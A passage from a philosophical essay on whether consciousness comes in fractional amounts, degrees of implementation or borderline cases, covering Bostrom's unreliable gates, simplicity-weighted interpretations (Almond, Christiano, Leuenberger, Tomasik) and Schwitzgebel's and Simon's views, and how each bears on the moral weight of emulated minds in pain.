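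Even so, a non-arbitrary threshold is possible. Some machines correct their own errors, and such a machine may keep up with them only below a certain error rate, beyond which they spread faster than it can fix them. A computationalist could say that a system runs a program only if it would recover from its errors. In a finite machine, the change from recovery to collapse would be steep but not perfectly sharp, so a few systems would be borderline. Most of Bostrom's series would fall clearly on one side or the other.

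Mogensen uses an analogy to suggest a different view of the middle of the series. He imagines writing the sentence "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again, pressing the pencil more lightly each time until there is nothing on the page. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright as long as the sentence can be read. He suggests that whatever carries an experience could likewise degrade gradually while the experience's content stayed the same, until nothing was left to carry it.

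Mogensen applies this analogy with a fading sentence to the replacement of neurons, but it also fits unreliable gates. The analogy is consistent with Bostrom's claim that the character of the experience stays the same, but it doesn't support his claim that there can be a fractional quantity of it. A faint sentence still counts as one sentence, not a fraction of one. Someone could therefore accept that implementation weakens by degrees and still count one whole experience until the implementation fails. Bostrom would object that this brings back the sharp cut-off. Mogensen thinks such a cut-off is perfectly intelligible, because we already understand how a slight further fading can leave no sentence at all. To answer him, Bostrom would have to show that an experience is more like the amount of pencil on the page than like the sentence.

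### Joe with less of the same experience

Bostrom thinks that fractional quantity undermines Chalmers's fading qualia argument, because Joe's red needn't turn to pink as it fades. Joe could instead have less and less of the same bright red, and he would then make no mistake about his experience, because its character wouldn't change. Bostrom claims only that this argument fails to show that a silicon brain would feel something, and he allows that there may be other good grounds for thinking it would.

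Mogensen replies that Bostrom describes only the middle of the replacement and needs to say what happens at the end. If every reduction in quantity leaves the character of the experience unchanged, then the robot with no neurons left has the experience too, and Chalmers was right. If the experience vanishes only at the last step, it disappears suddenly, and Bostrom does not dispute Chalmers's rejection of sudden disappearance.

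Bostrom can probably escape this dilemma. If Joe's quantity of experience were the share of his neurons that remained, the last replacement would remove the same tiny amount as every other. His experience of bright red would end at that step, but very little of it would be left by then. Chalmers's main objection to sudden disappearance was that it would require a break in the laws of nature, and a quantity that shrinks evenly to zero requires no such break. It would still be strange for a vivid experience to be present at one step and gone at the next, but it is hard to say how strange once we accept fractional quantities of experience.

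A bigger difficulty is that Bostrom's reason for believing in fractions doesn't apply to Joe. In Bostrom's series, quantity falls because the gates become less reliable. Chalmers's chips respond to signals exactly as neurons do and are just as reliable, so a computationalist has no reason to think that they reduce the quantity of experience. Only someone who already believes that experience depends on living tissue would expect Joe's quantity to fall, and that person would be taking the idea of fractional quantity from Bostrom without his argument for it. The possibility that Joe's quantity falls is enough for Bostrom's limited purpose, since Chalmers was trying to show that every way of fading is implausible, but it gives us no reason to think that Joe's experience does fade in this way.

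Mogensen also considers replacing all the neurons that handle vision first, which would seem to take away Joe's sight but leave his headache. He avoids this conclusion by assuming that conscious brain activity is holistic, so that the parts of the network that encode a headache produce one only within a larger pattern that covers the whole experience. If so, the remaining parts can't produce a headache by themselves, and partial content is impossible in such cases. Holism would also be a problem for Bostrom's account of the computer whose components we insulate one at a time, since he assumes that a duplicated stretch of circuit can support its own fragment of experience. A holist who thinks experience comes in degrees would have to apply them to the whole experience at once. The experience could have a fractional quantity, or, as Mogensen proposes, it could become less and less true that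 Joe is having it.

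## Weighting experience by the simplicity of the interpretation

Bostrom's question about unreliable gates assumes that we know which program the gates are supposed to run. The triviality argument undermines that assumption. Chalmers responds by denying that Putnam's rock runs the program, and Schweizer by giving up the idea that computation is enough for a mind. A few writers accept that the rock runs the program and remain computationalists. They hold that every system implements every computation, but they give each implementation a weight that shrinks as the mapping becomes more contrived. The weight determines how much of the experience there is, or how much it should count. On this view, a rock has the pains of Bishop's robot, but only in a minuscule amount.

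### Counting the bits in a mapping

These writers usually measure how contrived a mapping is by its *Kolmogorov complexity* (K). The K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. A string of a million digits that alternates between 0 and 1 has a low K, because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has a K of about a million. K doesn't depend on how long the program takes to run.

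The usual weight is 2^-K, so each extra bit halves it. If we write a program by tossing a coin for each bit, the chance of writing a particular K-bit program is 2^-K. Many longer programs also produce the same object, but Leonid Levin proved that they raise the total chance by at most a constant factor, so 2^-K is a reasonable estimate of that total.

We can treat a mapping as a program that takes a full description of a physical system and prints the states of a computation. For the two switches, the program only has to translate up as 1 and down as 0. Suppose we want to interpret a rock as running a computation with 300 two-valued components for 1,000 steps. A mapping that lists every value at every step takes about 300,000 bits. A shorter mapping might use the rock only as a clock and calculate the state for each minute from the computation's rules and starting state. It would be roughly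 as long as the rules and starting state plus any inputs. For anything as complicated as a human mind, both kinds of mapping would give the rock a weight of practically zero. A computer that really ran the computation would have a much shorter mapping, which would specify only where the computer stores each value and which voltages count as 1.

### Almond's hidden minds

Paul Almond defended a view of this kind in the comments on steven0461's 2009 forum post *Taking Occam Seriously*. He holds that a mind that is harder to find exists with less *measure*, a quantity that plays the same role as a number of observers but needn't be a whole number. If a short program can find a mind in an object, a larger share of all possible programs will find it too.

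Almond imagines a mind running on a computer that gradually encrypts itself, so that the mind becomes slightly harder to detect with each step. He asks when it would stop existing. One natural answer is that it stops when the program needed to find it becomes as long as the mind's own program, since the finding program could then do the mind's whole computation itself. Almond thinks this cutoff is arbitrary. He doesn't believe that a mind with a 10^21-bit program could be perfectly happy while a 10^21-bit program could find it, and then vanish when finding it took one more bit. A commenter called SilasBarta replied that nobody would buy a computer if reading its answers meant working them all out themselves. Almond agreed, but said he would also want his money back if the finding program were one bit shorter than the mind's, or even much shorter.

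The mind might instead become "partial" as it gets harder to find, but Almond asks what that would feel like. He thinks nothing would change for the mind, and that a loss of measure matters only statistically. Suppose you know you are one of two simulated people, each about to open a box. One will see a red ball and the other a blue ball, and somebody keeps making the "blue" simulation harder to find. Almond says you should become more and more confident that you will see red. Anyone who disagrees, he argues, has to name a point at which the "blue" simulation suddenly stops being a possibility. But one could also answer that you remain equally likely to be in either simulation until it becomes indeterminate whether the "blue" one is still running. Almond would need a further reason to think that ease of finding matters before then.

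SilasBarta also pointed out that the mapping for an ordinary computer stays the same as the program runs, whereas the mapping for a wall full of random molecules has to grow with every step. Whether the mapping grows seems a better way to tell real implementations from false ones than how long it is. Almond answered that we might be interested in only ten seconds of the run, for which a fixed mapping is enough. He could have added that if the program has no inputs, a mapping that contains the whole program needn't grow.

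But in that case the wall contributes nothing, and we could get the same mind by applying the same mapping to no object at all. Almond accepts this. He thinks that everything a program can extract from an object exists, including whatever a program can extract from no data. His view is therefore far from ordinary computationalism, according to which a mind needs a physical system to run it. Many computationalists would reject the view for this reason, but one group of writers had already adopted it as their starting point.

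### The universal distribution

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method of prediction that gives every possible series of observations the probability that a randomly chosen program would print it. These probabilities make up the *universal distribution*. Schmidhuber (2000), in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, used related ideas to ask which histories of the universe are likely. According to *UDASSA* on Issa Rice's wiki, Wei Dai was the first to combine the universal distribution with a theory of observers, on a mailing list about the idea that everything possible exists.

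The programmer Hal Finney briefly stated the theory in *UD + ASSA* (2005). He assumes that only patterns of information exist, and that the universal distribution gives each of them its measure. These patterns include *observer-moments*, stretches of experience too short for the observer to notice any change. The "absolute self-selection assumption" (ASSA) says that you should think of your present moment as a random draw from all observer-moments, weighted by their measure. Finney suspects that most of the measure of observers like us comes from programs with two parts, one that generates a universe and one that picks out an observer within it. Such a program can be much shorter than one that specifies the observer directly, because the laws of a universe may be simple even if its inhabitants aren't.

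Finney notes that his principle seems to imply that you might have been a table or the number 3. He replies that we should compare ourselves only with patterns similar to us in nature and complexity. This is sensible, but it means that the distribution alone doesn't determine which patterns have experiences.

Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist, arrived at the same theory independently in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (2011). He believes that a certain computation is necessary and sufficient for his experience, and that the computation need only be mathematically possible. On this theory, the probability of an experience falls exponentially with the complexity of specifying the computation. Christiano accepts that this conflicts with substrate independence, the idea that the kind of hardware running a computation makes no difference to the experience.

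Christiano applies the theory to a computer two atoms thick that we split into two computers. As in Bostrom's example of the insulated wires, this gives us two copies. But Christiano says that, at least in some circumstances, each copy also becomes harder to specify, and the two effects cancel out. One explanation is that a program looking for the computation in the thick computer can read either layer of atoms, so it has twice as many ways to succeed. After the split, the program needs one more bit to specify which copy to read. Each copy therefore has half the weight of the original, and the total doesn't change. Bostrom had to ask whether a partly insulated computer has 1.78 experiences, but on Christiano's view there is no increase from one to two to explain.

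Both founders of the theory had doubts about it. In *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, written five days after his summary, Finney discusses devices that could solve problems no program can solve. The universal distribution gives them a probability of zero, although we can't rule them out. Dai (2007) raises the same worry in *against UD+ASSA, part 2* and calls the theory a flawed stepping stone. He later told Christiano that he had given it up for updateless decision theory, which asks what an agent should choose without first settling which observer the agent is.

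### Leuenberger's two doors

Finney and Christiano use the weight mainly as a probability. Leuenberger (2021), in *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness*, treats it as an amount of experience and concludes that a digital emulation of a brain would have far less experience than the brain itself.

He asks you to imagine a broke philosopher who agrees to a brain scan and then waits in a room with a red door and a blue door. A scientist says over a video call that he is simulating the philosopher's brain and body, along with the room. The two versions talk to each other, but neither can tell which is the original. The scientist then says that the original will receive a large reward for leaving through the red door and nothing for leaving through the blue one. The simulated version will be tortured to death behind the red door and die painlessly behind the blue one. The torture is bad enough that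 the reward isn't worth a 50% chance of it.

Leuenberger's solution is to find the shortest program that would generate the philosopher's present experience. He assumes that the universe follows simple computable laws, that the philosopher's mind is somewhere in its history, and that the structure of an experience depends on how the mind functions. Given these assumptions, the program needs four parts, and he compares their lengths for a brain and for an emulation.

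| Part | What it does | Length for an emulation, compared with a brain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computes the whole history of the universe | The same, or almost the same |
| 2 | Finds the philosopher's mind in that history | A small difference, which part 3 outweighs |
| 3 | Works out from the physical events which computations the mind performed | Much longer |
| 4 | Derives the experience from those computations | Almost the same |

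Part 3 accounts for the difference because a program that recognises moving electric charges in a brain is already close to a description of what the neurons are doing. For a supercomputer, the program also has to decode the charges into binary digits, and the digits, through several layers of software, into the positions, shapes and voltages of simulated cells.

If the emulation's program is longer by δ bits, the philosopher is 2^δ times more likely to be the original. A difference of 20 bits makes the odds about a million to one. Software is usually far more complex than that, so Leuenberger's philosopher confidently takes the red door and the money. Leuenberger says the choice would be harder if the emulation ran on neuromorphic hardware, which copies the brain's structure in its circuits and needs no complicated software. Such a mind could even have more experience than a biological one.

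Leuenberger then moves from probability to quantity of consciousness. If a thousand people are at one place and ten at another, and you don't know where you are, you are a hundred times more likely to be at the first place, which also contains a hundred times as much consciousness. He considers reading the weight as the probability that a mind is conscious at all, but rejects this because it allows for people who believe they are conscious and aren't, though he admits that a mind with a very low weight would in practice be nearly the same as such a person.

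Suppose, in the choice between 200 subjects and 500, the 200 have biological brains and the 500 are emulations whose programs are 20 bits longer. Together, the emulations would have about 0.0005 of a pain. Leuenberger draws similar conclusions about uploading. If the weight of computers is very low, an old person who uploads their mind gains a worthless afterlife, and someone who makes digital copies of themselves to do tedious work needn't worry about the copies' suffering.

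The argument has a gap where the philosopher uses Occam's razor. We normally use it to choose the simplest theory that fits what we observe when only one theory is true, but here both versions of the philosopher exist. The simulated one has the same brain processes, so it reasons the same way, takes the red door and dies under torture. To say that you are unlikely to be that version, Leuenberger has to assume that you are a random draw in which simpler minds have a better chance, which is Finney's self-selection assumption. His example of the two places doesn't support this assumption, because the probabilities there follow from the number of people. It would be circular to use an assumed probability to show that the simulated philosopher has less experience.

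His estimate of δ also seems too high. A program that has computed the whole history of the universe can look up the simulator's documentation, and needs extra bits only to locate it. It could also try one decoding after another until it found something that behaved like a brain, because K ignores running time. The same objection applies to Almond's encrypted mind. If the mind used a 256-bit key, a program could try every key, so the encryption would add only the few instructions needed for the search. K measures how much we must specify to find a mind, which can differ greatly from how hard the search is. Leuenberger concedes that nobody can calculate accurate figures yet. It isn't even clear that δ is positive, because reading neural activity off individual particles could be more complicated than reading the sharply separated voltages of a chip.

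Finally, Leuenberger notes that the shortest program for a small animal's experience might not have these four parts. If the experience contains less information than a four-part program would, a program that printed the experience directly would be shorter. That program wouldn't describe the animal or its universe, so on his account the amount of such an experience wouldn't depend on what produced it.

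### Tomasik's weighted sum

Brian Tomasik, who writes the website Reducing Suffering, uses the same kind of weight for a different purpose, which is to make our judgements about what to care about more systematic. He thinks that only physics is fundamentally real, and that we attribute consciousness to physical systems much as we call some objects tables. On this view, there is no hidden fact about how much pain a system contains.

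Tomasik proposes that we judge a system by all its interpretations at once. Let p be the physical system and i an interpretation of it, so that c(p,i) is the computation that p runs under i. V is the moral value of a computation, and w is the weight we give to an interpretation. For each system the weights add up to 1. Then:

overall moral value of p = Σ V(c(p,i)) × w(p,i,c(p,i)), summed over all interpretations i.

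Suppose for simplicity that the two switches have only three interpretations. They can be interpreted as the counter (K = 10), as a relabelled counter (K = 12) or, in a very contrived way, as a mind in pain (K = 30). Weights proportional to 2^-K are then about 0.8, 0.2 and 0.0000008. If the counters have no moral value and the pain has a value of −100, the value of the switches is about −0.00008.

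Since the weights must add up to 1, Tomasik's formula gives an average over a system's interpretations. In Shagrir's circuit, the same voltages implement two equally complex automata. If both were minds in pain, Chalmers would count two whole minds. On Tomasik's formula, if both mappings were equally simple, they would share the weight, and the circuit would be only as bad as one of those minds. If we treat two brains as a single system, a second headache adds to the total only if some interpretation covers both brains and we give its computation twice the value of one headache.

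Tomasik suggests several criteria for setting the weights:

- *Simplicity.* A mapping that treats high voltage as 1 everywhere in a computer should have more weight than one that decides separately for each memory cell. He notes that 2^-K also favours very simple computations, which might then dominate the total.
- *Reliability.* He takes this from Chalmers's objection to Putnam. An interpretation should have less weight if the system would have broken the rules in slightly different conditions.
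- *Counterfactual robustness.* An interpretation should have less weight if the system would have gone wrong with different inputs.

Chalmers would give an interpretation no weight if it was not counterfactually robust. Tomasik is reluctant to go that far because, like Bishop, he finds it odd that deleting a program's unused branches would make it less conscious.

The formula can measure several kinds of fault on one scale, since the errors of the unreliable switches and the complexity of the Gray-code mapping would both reduce the same weight. But Tomasik doesn't say how many bits of complexity should count the same as a given loss of reliability, so whoever uses the formula has to decide.

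He also considers deriving the weights from Bayes' theorem. We pretend that some computation c, under some interpretation i, produced the physical system, and ask how probable each pair is given what the system did:

P(c,i | p) ∝ P(p | c,i) × P(c,i).

The last term would favour simple computations and interpretations, perhaps through 2^-K. The term before it would favour those that predict the system's behaviour in detail. Their product might balance the two, but Tomasik worries that it would converge on the laws of physics. Suppose we record a voltage many times, with 10 bits of precision each time. A computation that predicts only whether the voltage is high or low predicts one bit of each reading. The laws of physics, with the exact starting conditions, might predict all ten. Even if they took 10,000 more bits to write down, they would have the higher probability after about 1,100 readings.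 Given enough data, the best interpretation of a brain is that it computes its own physics. Tomasik calls this reasonable but says that it defeats the purpose, since functionalists wanted to describe the brain at a higher level. We could ask the computation to predict only whether each voltage is high or low, but then we would have chosen the level of detail ourselves.

Tomasik says early drafts of Caspar Oesterheld's "Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models" may have influenced a few of these proposals. Preference utilitarians want to satisfy preferences, so they need to know which preferences a physical system has. This raises the same problem of interpretation, because a contrived mapping could attribute any preference to a rock. But someone can have a preference without feeling anything, so a low weight on a preference wouldn't imply less experience.

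### The choice of reference machine

K depends on the reference machine. For any two machines, a translator lets one run the other's programs, so the two values of K for an object never differ by more than the length of a translator. Mathematicians can often ignore this constant because they study what happens as objects get longer. But here we are comparing two particular objects, a brain and an emulation, and a constant of a few hundred bits would be much larger than Leuenberger's 20. We could even design a machine with a very short built-in instruction for decoding one company's brain emulator, and on that machine the emulation could have more experience than the brain.

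Leuenberger says the reference machine should be very simple, but we would need some measure of simplicity to compare machines. When a commenter asked Christiano which machine to use, he said he had no idea how to choose. Almond proposed testing pairs of programming languages against each other to find the one with the least bias towards particular uses, without relying on a third language. Another commenter replied that this would only replace one bias with another.

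This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the weight is a real quantity. The amount of pain in an emulated brain can't depend on which machine a theorist prefers, so one machine would have to be the objectively correct one, and we have no idea how to find out which. Tomasik can treat the choice of machine as another moral judgement.

### Adding a layer of software

Suppose engineers move an emulated brain onto a new computer and run it inside a program that imitates the old one. Every simulated neuron does what it did before, and the subject can't notice any change. But a mapping from the new computer's voltages to the neurons now also has to decode the imitation. If this makes the mapping's description ten bits longer, the subject's weight falls to about a thousandth of what it was. If the subject is in pain, the engineers have, by this measure, removed 99.9% of the pain without making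 it feel any milder, and they could remove most of the rest by adding another layer of imitation.

Simplicity weights imply that adding a layer of software beneath an emulated brain makes a large moral difference. Most computationalists would find this hard to believe, since they think the computation is what matters, however many layers of software lie beneath it. Christiano is willing to give up substrate independence, partly because he found that his earlier way of reasoning about simulations was inconsistent. Tomasik's own views conflict. In *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, he proposes that two versions of your brain deserve equal moral weight if you can't tell from the inside which one you are. The emulated brain can't tell whether it has the extra layer, so by this criterion the layer makes no moral difference. Tomasik admits he has trouble accepting some consequences of his criterion.

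### A real quantity or a choice about what to value

Simplicity weights have no natural unit like the one on Bostrom's scale, where a perfectly reliable computer produces one whole mind. Almond says that there are no absolute numbers of minds and that we should think in terms of density. Leuenberger likewise describes the quantity of consciousness on one substrate only relative to others. We could still say that one system has 0.3 of the pain of another, which corresponds to a difference of about 1.7 bits. But no particular amount would count as one whole pain, and almost any two physically different systems would have different amounts of pain.

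Tomasik doesn't need a unit, because his weights express how much he cares, and he can change them if they have an unacceptable consequence. He could decide, for example, that software layers shouldn't count, and no discovery about brains or computers could show that he was wrong. Leuenberger can't do this, because he claims as a matter of fact that the emulated philosopher has far less experience. If he is right, it would be a mistake to give the simulated victim's torture the same importance as a human being's, but if he is wrong, his philosopher has let someone suffer in full for the reward.

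## Borderline implementation as a fraction, an uncertainty or no fact

Bostrom and Leuenberger both think a badly implemented mind has a definite amount of experience, even if we can't yet calculate it. Suppose an emulation of a brain in pain is implemented to degree 0.3, on whatever scale turns out to be right. This might mean that 0.3 of a pain exists. The number could instead express our uncertainty, with a 30% chance of one whole pain and a 70% chance of none. Or there might be no fact about whether the emulation is in pain, in which case 0.3 would only measure how close it comes to being a clear case of pain.

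Philosophers call the absence of a fact *indeterminacy*. For example, a man with a little hair may be neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, and counting his hairs would not settle the matter. Philosophers disagree about whether experience can be indeterminate in this way.

### Schwitzgebel's four options

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, argues that there can be borderline cases of consciousness, in which experience is neither definitely present nor definitely absent. By "consciousness" he means having any experience at all. He thinks there are only four options: nothing is conscious, everything is conscious, a sharp line separates conscious systems from the rest, or some systems are borderline cases.

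Saying that everything is conscious doesn't avoid the problem, because we would still have to decide which collections of particles count as conscious systems. If every collection counts, each particle in your body belongs to perhaps 10^(10^79) of them. Someone who says that nothing is conscious will still need a concept that separates people who are awake from stones, and the same question will arise about that concept. So either there is a sharp line or there are borderline cases.

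Most scientific theories of consciousness tie it to something that comes in degrees. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available for uses such as speech, memory and planning, but the theory doesn't specify exactly how widely. Schwitzgebel, in *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, points out that an AI system could make information available to only some of its processes, which might make it a borderline case. The reliability of a computer's gates also comes in degrees. By the same reasoning, for some computers in Bostrom's series of less and less reliable ones, there would be no fact about whether they are in pain.

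A defender of the sharp line has to say how much experience appears when a system crosses it. If a lot appears at once, we should expect other things to change too, as when water freezes and we can suddenly cut a block out of it or rest a coin on it. But falling asleep and going under anaesthetic don't always involve a sudden change in many brain functions together, and the abilities of animals form something close to a continuum. The defender could answer that consciousness switches on while everything else stays nearly the same. Schwitzgebel objects that consciousness would then make almost no difference to what anyone does or thinks. This objection applies fully to Bostrom's series, where the gates give the same outputs on every perfect run, so a sudden appearance of pain would change nothing else.

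Alternatively, only a tiny bit of experience might appear at the line between nonconscious and conscious systems. Schwitzgebel calls this the Luminous Penny View, because someone with a single penny definitely has money, though hardly any. He objects that we can't find an animal that plausibly has so little experience. A lizard has complex vision, so if it has any visual experience, it presumably experiences more than a small grey dot. The same goes for ants and snails, so we would have to look all the way down to something as simple as a thermostat.

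Bostrom's view avoids this objection, although Schwitzgebel doesn't consider that view here. The objection assumes that a small amount of experience must be a simple experience. If quantity is separate from character, a system just past the line could have a rich, detailed experience in a very small quantity. So fractional quantity allows a definite boundary without a big jump, at least in cases like the unreliable computer, where there is independent reason to think that quantity varies.

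### Whether a borderline experience is imaginable

Many philosophers reject borderline consciousness because they can't imagine it. Schwitzgebel and Nelson illustrate the difficulty with Marcel, who is tasting a cake, feeling the warmth of his tea and remembering his childhood. If we take away the taste and the warmth, he is a conscious person with fewer experiences, not a person who is one third conscious. We can then make the memory vaguer until only a glimmer of a bedroom lamp remains, but he is still having an experience until we remove that too. A review of Michael Tye's book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews compares consciousness to a light, which may be dim but is still definitely on.

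Schwitzgebel replies that the demand to imagine a borderline experience is paradoxical. Imagining an experience means imagining what it is like to have it, and there is nothing it is definitely like to be in a borderline state. On his view, we can therefore imagine only definite cases, so our failure to imagine a borderline one is no reason to reject it. He compares the objection to that of a schoolchild who rejects the square root of −1 because nobody can hold that many pebbles.

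He also distinguishes borderline consciousness from vague content. Someone can picture a speckled hen without picturing any particular number of speckles, but they are definitely picturing a hen. Partial content isn't borderline experience either. When the brain in Mallah's example loses part of a sum, the remaining parts are still fully present.

This reply removes an objection, but it doesn't show that borderline experiences exist. Schwitzgebel argues that they do because consciousness has a graded basis and the other options fail. A graded basis also fits fractional quantities, and Schwitzgebel and Nelson leave room for both. Suppose a brain's workspace supported no subject at size 1,000 and one subject at size 2,000. We could describe the sizes in between with fractions, which might rise evenly with size or in some other way. We could also use a number to record how close a system is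 to being a definite case, or write {0, 1} to mean that there is no fact about which of the two is right.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson say philosophers they talk to find fractions harder to accept than indeterminacy, partly because it isn't obvious what would make a system 0.8 of a subject instead of 0.7. But they have never seen a well-developed argument against fractions from someone who accepts a naturalistic view of consciousness. They also mention an objection that applies only to indeterminacy. Some philosophers think nothing can be vague at the most basic level of reality. If they are right and the unity of a person's experiences belongs to that level, that unity can't be vague, though it might still come in exact degrees.

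### Simon's case against borderline consciousness

*Vagueness and Zombies* (Simon 2016) argues in more detail that there are no borderline cases of consciousness. The argument begins with a general claim about vague words, which Simon calls the Positive Characterization Thesis. If something is a borderline case of a word, some description of it would show any sufficiently competent speaker why it is borderline. For example, a man's height of 5'10" shows that he is a borderline case of "tall" compared with ordinary European men.

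He then appeals to *zombies*, imaginary beings that are physically exactly like us but have no experiences. Many philosophers think that zombies are conceivable, even if none could really exist. If they are right, no physical description of a system, however complete, lets us rule out that it definitely has no experiences. A description that showed the system to be a borderline case of consciousness would rule that out, so no physical description can show that a system is a borderline case. Suppose a computer's gates are right 75% of the time. We can still conceive of the computer as definitely feeling nothing, so the figure doesn't show that its pain is borderline, whereas a man's height can show that he is borderline tall.

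Simon considers whether a description that isn't purely physical would do better:

- "A borderline case of consciousness" only asserts that the case is borderline, without showing why.
- "Either in pain or feeling nothing, with no fact about which" moves the problem to the word "pain", for which we would need another description.
- Descriptions of someone drifting off to sleep, or straining to hear a fading sound, are compatible with an exact cut-off that we don't know about.

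He concludes that consciousness has no borderline cases, with one possible exception. If consciousness depends on an inner nature of matter that physics doesn't describe, then concepts of that nature, which we don't yet have, might reveal borderline cases. He also leaves open whether consciousness could be indeterminate for reasons other than vagueness.

If experience has no borderline cases, computationalism has a serious problem, because any account of implementation that tolerates some errors will probably have them. The two then couldn't match exactly. Either there is a precise threshold, so that a computer whose gates are right 74.31% of the time might be in pain while one at 74.30% is not, or experience depends on something other than implementation. Simon makes a similar point about the leading analyses of consciousness, which all use vague terms and so could be at best approximately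 correct. The problem is worse for Chalmers, because he thinks zombies are conceivable. The class of automata that produce minds would need an exact boundary, and it would be hard to explain why the boundary falls where it does.

But Simon's argument leaves another option, because it doesn't exclude fractional quantities of experience. He accepts that experience can be more or less intense, and denies only that it can be more or less true that a system has any. On Bostrom's view, 0.001 of a pain is definitely some pain, and the sharp line falls where the quantity reaches zero. If the quantity is 2r − 1, where r is the gates' reliability, it reaches zero when the gates are right exactly half the time, so that their outputs are independent of their inputs. That is the least arbitrary place for a line in the whole series. A drawback is that a computer whose gates are right 50.1% of the time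 would have 0.002 of a pain whenever all its outputs happened to be correct.

Schwitzgebel replies to Simon that our failure to describe borderline cases may only show that we don't understand consciousness very well. He suggests that people in 1500 might have thought that gold shaded gradually into lead and that living things were sharply distinct from non-living ones. The reverse turned out to be closer to the truth, but their words "gold" and "alive" still referred to real things.

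Simon can accept much of this. If "water" refers to a particular chemical substance, he says, a mixture of 75% water and 25% of some lookalike is a borderline case, even if some speakers don't realise it. The disagreement depends on whether "experience" works like "water". A computationalist who thinks "pain" refers to whatever computation underlies pains can say that a physical description does pick out the borderline cases, whether or not anyone can tell. Simon thinks the rules for using words about experience don't connect them to physical facts in this way, and that this is why zombies are conceivable. Someone who doesn't find zombies conceivable has little reason to accept his conclusion.

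### Sharpening the concept of a mind

Bostrom suggests that people who think there is no fact about the middle of his series could treat fractional numbers of minds as a "specification" of our ordinary concept of a mind. This would let us state truths that the ordinary concept is "too blunt to capture".

Whether the resulting number would be a discovery or a stipulation depends on what makes it correct. Sharpening a concept sometimes leads to a discovery, as when chemists defined gold by the number of protons in its atoms, which explains how gold behaves. But Bostrom's series doesn't supply anything similar. The three scales considered earlier give very different answers for the same run, and if there was no fact about the quantity before we chose a scale, none of them can be the right one. We could measure the gates' reliability, which is a real property, but calling some function of it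 "the quantity of pain" would be our decision.

Bostrom makes two proposals. His main claim is that the quantity of experience varies smoothly with reliability, and if that is true, there is a correct number to find. His suggestion about specification is for people who reject that claim, and it gives them a stipulation. A stipulation can be useful, as the legal age of adulthood is, but it isn't a reason to care less about someone's pain. If we decide to count an emulation's pain as 0.3, we can't justify helping it less by saying that only 0.3 of a pain exists.

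An essay on Tomasik's website Reducing Suffering says that the boundary of consciousness is "a semantic and moral issue" with no objectively correct answer. It lists 24 events in a story about someone who steps on a tack, from buying a map to resolving never to use tacks again. On global workspace theory, the pain begins at the fourteenth event, when the brain broadcasts the signal widely. A theory that requires thoughts about one's own experiences might choose the fifteenth event, and one that requires speech might choose the seventeenth. Tomasik suggests giving moral weight to the whole process, with the most weight around the central events and less towards the edges. He notes that if the weight never falls to zero, we will have to care a tiny bit about the nerve signals in the foot.

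### A choice involving 1,000 emulations

None of these writers gives the following example. Suppose that 1,000 emulations are in pain, each with a degree of implementation of 0.3, and we can relieve either all of them or 250 people in equally bad pain.

If 0.3 is a quantity, the emulations have 300 pains between them. Someone who wants to relieve as much pain as possible should help them, since 300 is more than 250.

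If 0.3 is a probability, we need to know whether the emulations share the same fate. They all run on the same kind of hardware, so the question of whether it supports pain probably has one answer for all of them. There is then a 30% chance of 1,000 pains and a 70% chance of none. The expectation, which is the average weighted by probability, is again 300, but the likeliest outcome is that helping the emulations achieves nothing. Someone who cares only about the expectation should still help them, while someone who dislikes that risk might help the 250 people. (If each emulation had its own separate 30% chance, between 250 and 350 of them would almost certainly be in pain, and the choice would hardly differ from the one involving quantities.)

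Research also has a different value if 0.3 is a probability. Finding out whether the hardware supports pain before choosing would let us help the emulations if it did and the people if it didn't, raising the expected number of pains relieved from 300 to 475 (0.3 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 250). If 0.3 is an established quantity, there is no such question left to investigate.

If there is no fact about whether the emulations are in pain, neither calculation applies. A thousand men who are all borderline bald don't add up to 300 bald men, even if we can measure exactly how close each one is to baldness. Nor is there a 30% chance that they are all bald. Calculating an expectation requires that one of the outcomes occurs, and here neither "1,000 pains" nor "none" is the true description.

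| What 0.3 means | Pain among the emulations | Emulations or 250 people? | Value of finding out more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quantity | 300 pains | The emulations | None, once we know the quantity |
| A shared probability | 1,000 pains (30%) or none (70%) | The emulations by expectation, with a 70% chance of achieving nothing | Up to 175 more pains relieved |
| Closeness to a definite case | No fact about whether there are 1,000 or none | Not settled | None, since there is nothing to find out |

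There is less guidance about how to act when there is no fact about whether a being is conscious. Simon asks whether a being could have borderline moral status and says this probably depends on whether it could be borderline conscious. Schwitzgebel leaves the moral status of animals as "an exercise for the reader". But there are several ways to proceed.

Epistemicists think that every vague word has an exact boundary that we can't know. For them, apparent indeterminacy is a kind of ignorance, so we could go back to calculating the expectation. Stephen Schiffer thinks that our attitude to a borderline case is a special kind of partial belief, which doesn't follow the usual rules of probability. On his view, we could believe to degree 0.3 that the emulations are in pain and still not be justified in multiplying 0.3 by 1,000.

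Another approach is to consider every acceptable way of making "pain" more precise and choose an option that is best on all of them. On this approach, we should relieve the emulations if doing so requires no sacrifice, because it would help if they are in pain and harm nobody if they aren't. But it doesn't settle whether to help the emulations or the 250 people, because helping the emulations is better if we count their pains and worse if we don't.

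We might then say that either choice is permissible, but only if we stick to one way of counting. Suppose we plan to relieve the 250 people, but switch to relieving the emulations because that is better on one way of counting. We then switch to relieving 240 people because that is better than relieving the emulations on the other way of counting. We end up relieving 240 people instead of 250, which is worse on both ways of counting.

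Tomasik's gradual weights would avoid this problem, because someone who adopts a weight of 0.3 will always count the emulations' pain as 300. This gives the same answer as fractional quantity, but the reason for choosing 0.3 is moral. Someone who chose a weight of 0.1 would help the 250 people.

### Why the emulations can't tell us

Asking the emulations whether they are in pain would not settle the question, because on a perfect run an emulation says exactly what it would have said on sound hardware. If a person with that brain would complain of a terrible headache, so will the emulation, whether there is 0.3 of a headache, a whole headache, no headache, or no fact about it.

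The emulation can't do much better by examining its own experience, because a fractional pain would feel like a whole one, and Mallah's partial brain couldn't notice its losses either. Perhaps someone who is definitely in pain can be certain that some pain exists. But an emulation that felt nothing would reason the same way and claim the same certainty, so other people couldn't use its claim to determine whether it was in pain.

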